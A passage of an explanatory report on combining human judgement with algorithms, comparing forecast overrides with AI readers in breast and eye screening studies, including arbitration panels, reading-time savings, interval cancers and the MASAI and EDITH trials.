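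The advantage disappears if planners read the history without random error, because the company can then subtract the software's forecast from theirs and recover the adjustment. It also shrinks if they judge their private information badly. If they misjudge its effect by 200 units instead of 50, the remaining errors are 89 and 91.

None of these studies compares free overrides, a fixed average and adjustments for private information on the same company's products. An invented example shows how they differ. The software forecasts 1,000 units each time and doesn't know about promotions. The planner always reads the sales history 100 units too high.

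| Situation | Actual demand | Planner's own forecast | Equal average | Software plus adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Promotion, judged correctly | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Promotion, effect overestimated by 300 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

Planners who can override freely can set the final forecast to their own or to any other number. The experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggest that they would often blend their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. The adjustment is best in the first two situations, but in the third the average happens to cancel the planner's optimism. The company records suggest that such optimism is common when planners expect sales to rise.

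A company could correct for bias in its planners' adjustments by scaling new ones according to how earlier ones turned out. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a bias correction improved forecasts that planners had already adjusted. In the older data from the manufacturers, a formula that reweighted upward overrides lowered their median error from 21.7% to 18.9%, compared with 21.0% for the software alone. The formula made almost no difference to downward overrides, which planners had already judged about right.

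Such a correction needs a record of each adjustment and the reason for it, so that planners can compare a new promotion with similar past ones. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Planners may also try to offset the correction. If they know that the company will cut their upward adjustments by a third, they may start making them 50% larger.

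## Breast screening with an algorithm as a reader

In most organised breast screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, according to the Norwegian paper *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. A consensus or arbitration process usually follows if they disagree or both find something suspicious. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two readers and a head radiologist hold a conference and recall the woman for more tests if the finding still looks suspicious. A programme can replace one reader with an algorithm and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

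Screening is the best-documented case of cross-checking because programmes later learn about many of their misses. Some women whom the readers cleared are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment, often after noticing symptoms. Doctors call these interval cancers. Other cancers appear at the next screening round. Researchers can then check whether either reader, or an algorithm, had flagged the earlier mammogram.

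In human double reading, the second reader's judgement is often not fully independent of the first's. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five UK screening services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. That decision can't influence an algorithm that reads only the images.

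### Replacing the second reader in the NHS

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of arbitration in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres in London, most of them screened in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the algorithm could not process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with inadequate records, leaving 45,602. One arm used the decisions of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. The other kept the first reader and replaced the second with an algorithm made by Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the study.

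Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration. In this study, 22 readers working in pairs made new arbitration decisions on 8,732 cases. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then at either the opinions of the two human readers or one reader's opinion and the algorithm's marks. They therefore knew which warnings came from the algorithm. Only one had used AI before, though all had trained on 100 cases that showed the algorithm's decision and the correct answer.

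After arbitration, the arm with the algorithm caught 49.2% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the arm with two people caught 48.0%. Specificity was 96.8% with the algorithm and 96.5% with two people. Sensitivity looks low because about half of these cancers were found only after the screening round. The algorithm was non-inferior on both measures, meaning that the study ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points. For sensitivity, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. The five-point margin was generous for specificity, where a loss that large would have meant more than 2,200 extra needless recalls, but the actual difference slightly favoured the algorithm.

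The algorithm halved the number of screen readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction was 46% if two people still read the images it can't process. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, but the increase depended on local rules. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. At the other, where a panel already reviewed every case that either reader flagged, it rose by 22%.

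Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. However, their own counts give a saving of about 34% on that assumption. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption and found a saving of 32%.

### What arbitration removed

The table shows how many women at least one reader flagged, and how many the programme would have recalled after arbitration.

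| Outcome | Women | Two people: flagged / recalled | Person and algorithm: flagged / recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 352 | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Cancer found between screenings | 136 | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 8.7% / 3.5% | 11.8% / 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the arm with the algorithm flagged 44 of the interval cancers, and two people flagged 21. After arbitration the counts were 12 and 8, so the algorithm's apparent ability to find cancers years earlier had almost disappeared.

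But the algorithm was usable only with arbitration. The panels overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, along with 93 of its correct warnings. If the programme had instead recalled every woman whom the first reader or the algorithm flagged, it could have found up to 117 more cancers, but with about 3,860 more needless recalls, or 33 for each additional cancer.

The panels retained 93% of the cancers that the original programme had also found. With the other cancers, they did about as well as if they had recalled flagged women at random. In the arm with the algorithm, the panels recalled 27% of flagged women without cancer, 27% of those with interval cancers and 24% of those whose cancers appeared at the next round. In the arm with two people, the figures were 40%, 38% and 43%. The numbers of cancers are small, but the pattern was similar in both arms.

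Some of the discarded warnings were less useful than they look. Experts had marked the tumour's true position for 84 of the 93 cancers. Of these 84, the algorithm had marked only the right spot in 24, the right spot among others in 20, one of several tumours in four, and the wrong place in 36. A woman recalled because of a mark in the wrong place might have been sent home after tests there found nothing. The fall from 32.4% to 8.8% therefore overstates the loss from arbitration.

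Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why the panels rejected correct warnings. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, while half of all the women in the algorithm's arm who went to arbitration did. The algorithm does not use earlier images, so readers who saw no change since the last one may have felt safe in overruling it. They may also have been distracted by its false marks, which averaged 1.27 per case for these women and 0.52 across all cancer cases. The algorithm also displayed no confidence score or reason. Scepticism was usually right, because 93% of the women whose cases the panels saw, across both arms, did not have cancer.

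A simulation would not have shown these effects. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the same algorithm, using data from five services, cancer detection rose by 17.7% or more. With real panels, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the algorithm, compared with 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the algorithm at 12 live screening sites without letting its answers affect anyone's care. They had used data from about 2016 to set its threshold for flagging a case. In 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the algorithm's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A programme that relied on the original threshold would have sent its arbitration panels more cases than they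 could handle.

### A tie-breaker who sees neither answer

The hybrid confirmation tree assumes an independent tie-breaker, but the NHS panels saw the earlier opinions. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the tree with an independent tie-breaker on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. Three specialists had labelled every image separately, and the researchers built the tree from those labels. Two of the authors work for VUNO, which makes the algorithm.

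The tree needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for ordinary double reading. Accuracy did not differ significantly for diabetic eye disease and blocked retinal veins. For macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed, ordinary double reading caught 84.5% of cases and the tree caught 84.2% to 95.0%, depending on which two specialists took part.

The tree corrected most of the algorithm's false alarms but few of its misses. For macular degeneration, it corrected 64% to 94% of the false alarms but only 3% to 30% of the misses. It can correct a miss only if both specialists spot the disease. The results also make ordinary double reading look better than it is, because the same three specialists helped to set the reference answers.

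### Telling the second reader who went first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people treat a first reading that they can see. At a hospital in Strasbourg, four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women. Each case already carried marks from a first reader, chosen at random to be either an algorithm or one of five other radiologists. In a random half of the cases, the second reader was told which it was. The second reader could accept, remove or add marks. Their decision was final, with no arbitration, so the design is closer to advice than to cross-checking.

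Second readers treated the algorithm's marks more critically than a colleague's. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final answer were 2.14 times as high if the algorithm had read first (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Doubling the odds would raise a 40% chance of correcting an error to about 57%. The advantage came mainly from cases where the algorithm raised a false alarm, which readers had learned to expect after seeing a summary of its performance.

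Even so, final accuracy was lower when the algorithm read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The algorithm was about as sensitive as the average radiologist but less specific (71.5% against 84.5%). The second readers removed many, but not all, of its extra false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the algorithm had correctly marked, but none that a colleague had marked.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of all cases, including those with no error to correct, when they knew whether the first reader was a human or AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The paper's abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was AI, but its results section gives the figures for human and AI first readers together. Disclosure also improved the final decisions overall, whereas in some experiments on alertness, more corrections came with more new mistakes.

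These radiologists seem to defer much less than those who received planted wrong suggestions in other experiments. One reason may be that most of the errors they corrected were visible marks. The first readers together removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

The study was also far from ordinary screening. Eighty-five of the 220 women had cancer, compared with the usual share of below 1%, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to consult. After Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to match a normal population, the recall rate was 20.8% with the algorithm first and 16.8% with a person first, several times the 4% in the NHS study. Co-author Mickaël Tardy works for Hera-MI, which makes the algorithm. The effect of disclosure needs testing in routine screening, where readers rarely see a cancer.

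### Independent algorithms in live screening

Other studies added an algorithm to screening while it was under way. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an algorithm judged each mammogram separately, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the algorithm found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). Sossavi and colleagues report that replacing one radiologist with the algorithm halved the readings but raised arbitrations by 38%.

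A later analysis looked at how the consensus panels responded to each kind of warning. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
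| Algorithm | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Algorithm and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Algorithm and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels recalled women flagged only by the algorithm a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, but the recalled women in the first group were six times as likely to have cancer. Sossavi and colleagues take this as evidence that panels give an algorithm's warnings too little weight. The panels may instead have picked out the few obvious cancers and rightly dismissed the rest. Follow-up will help decide between these explanations, because cancers that the panels wrongly dismissed should be found later. AuntMinnie reported that the follow-up analysis was still to come.

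The table also shows that agreement between the algorithm and a radiologist was a much stronger sign of cancer than agreement between two radiologists. Mammograms flagged by both radiologists but not the algorithm led to a cancer diagnosis 14 times in 1,000, compared with 97 times in 1,000 for those flagged by the algorithm and only one radiologist, even though panels recalled fewer of the women in the second group.

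Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both radiologists and added an algorithm as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists did not see the algorithm's results until the consensus conference. The algorithm sent 861 more cases to the conference, which recalled 149 more women and found 10 more cancers, an increase of 9.5% over the 105 found by double reading. The researchers estimate that one radiologist and the algorithm would have found 110 or 111 cancers, but the difference from 105 could be due to chance.

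The human readers and the algorithm tended to miss different tumours. The nine invasive cancers that only the algorithm flagged were all of a less aggressive type. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive. The study had no long-term follow-up, so its figures leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

A programme can also change who settles a disagreement. Lehnen and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist, rather than a conference, reviewed the cases that only the algorithm had flagged. Detection was 7% higher than with double reading.

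### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised trial with final results, MASAI in Sweden, tested a different use of an algorithm. It followed 105,915 women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Half had standard double reading. For the others, an algorithm sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The algorithm also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

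Women screened with the algorithm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of 20%, the margin set beforehand, but did not show a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the algorithm and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis, the algorithm cut screen readings by 44%.

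MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can use an algorithm to save work without missing more cancers. It doesn't show whether independent checking works, because the radiologists saw the algorithm's risk score and marks before they decided. The trial combined this advice with a rule for dividing up the cases, and its results don't show how much each contributed.

A British trial, EDITH, will compare the two uses directly. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three arms: an algorithm that replaces the second reader, an algorithm that sorts cases, and ordinary double reading. The researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to an arm, covering about 660,000 women in total. The trial began in November 2026 and should run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening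 trial* (2026).

### From mammograms to forecasts

An organisation that sends disputed forecasts to a second expert could copy the NHS study's main measurement. Suppose a city's algorithm warns that certain rail lines will open late, and a panel reviews each warning that the engineer disputes. The city should record every warning, including those the panel rejects, and later compare the share of correct warnings that the panel upheld with the share of incorrect ones. If the panel upheld 27% of each, it was reducing the number of warnings without making them more accurate. The city couldn't discover this by tracking only the upheld warnings.

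The threshold problem also applies to forecasting. The number of cases sent to arbitration depends on how readily the algorithm disagrees, and that can change when the data change. A forecasting team should therefore track the number of disputes from the first week, well before it can score any forecasts against outcomes.

Rejecting most of the algorithm's warnings suited breast screening but could do serious harm elsewhere. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, so a panel that rejects three-quarters of the warnings is usually right to do so. If a quarter of rail lines open late and most of an algorithm's warnings about delays are correct, a panel that rejected the same share would discard more correct warnings than false ones.

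Readers of a mammogram mostly share the same evidence. The closest thing to private information is the earlier images, which the NHS panels could see and the algorithm did not use. These images helped the panels to clear healthy women but may have misled them about some cancers. Arbitration might work better in forecasting, where an arbiter can check a claim that a contractor has gone bankrupt, than in screening, where a panel of radiologists can only look again at the same pictures. None of the screening studies tested this.

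Few forecasting teams could collect this much evidence. The NHS study included 45,602 women but had only 136 interval cancers on which to judge its panels. A city that disputes 20 forecasts a year would need decades to collect as many informative cases, unless it pooled its records with other cities'.
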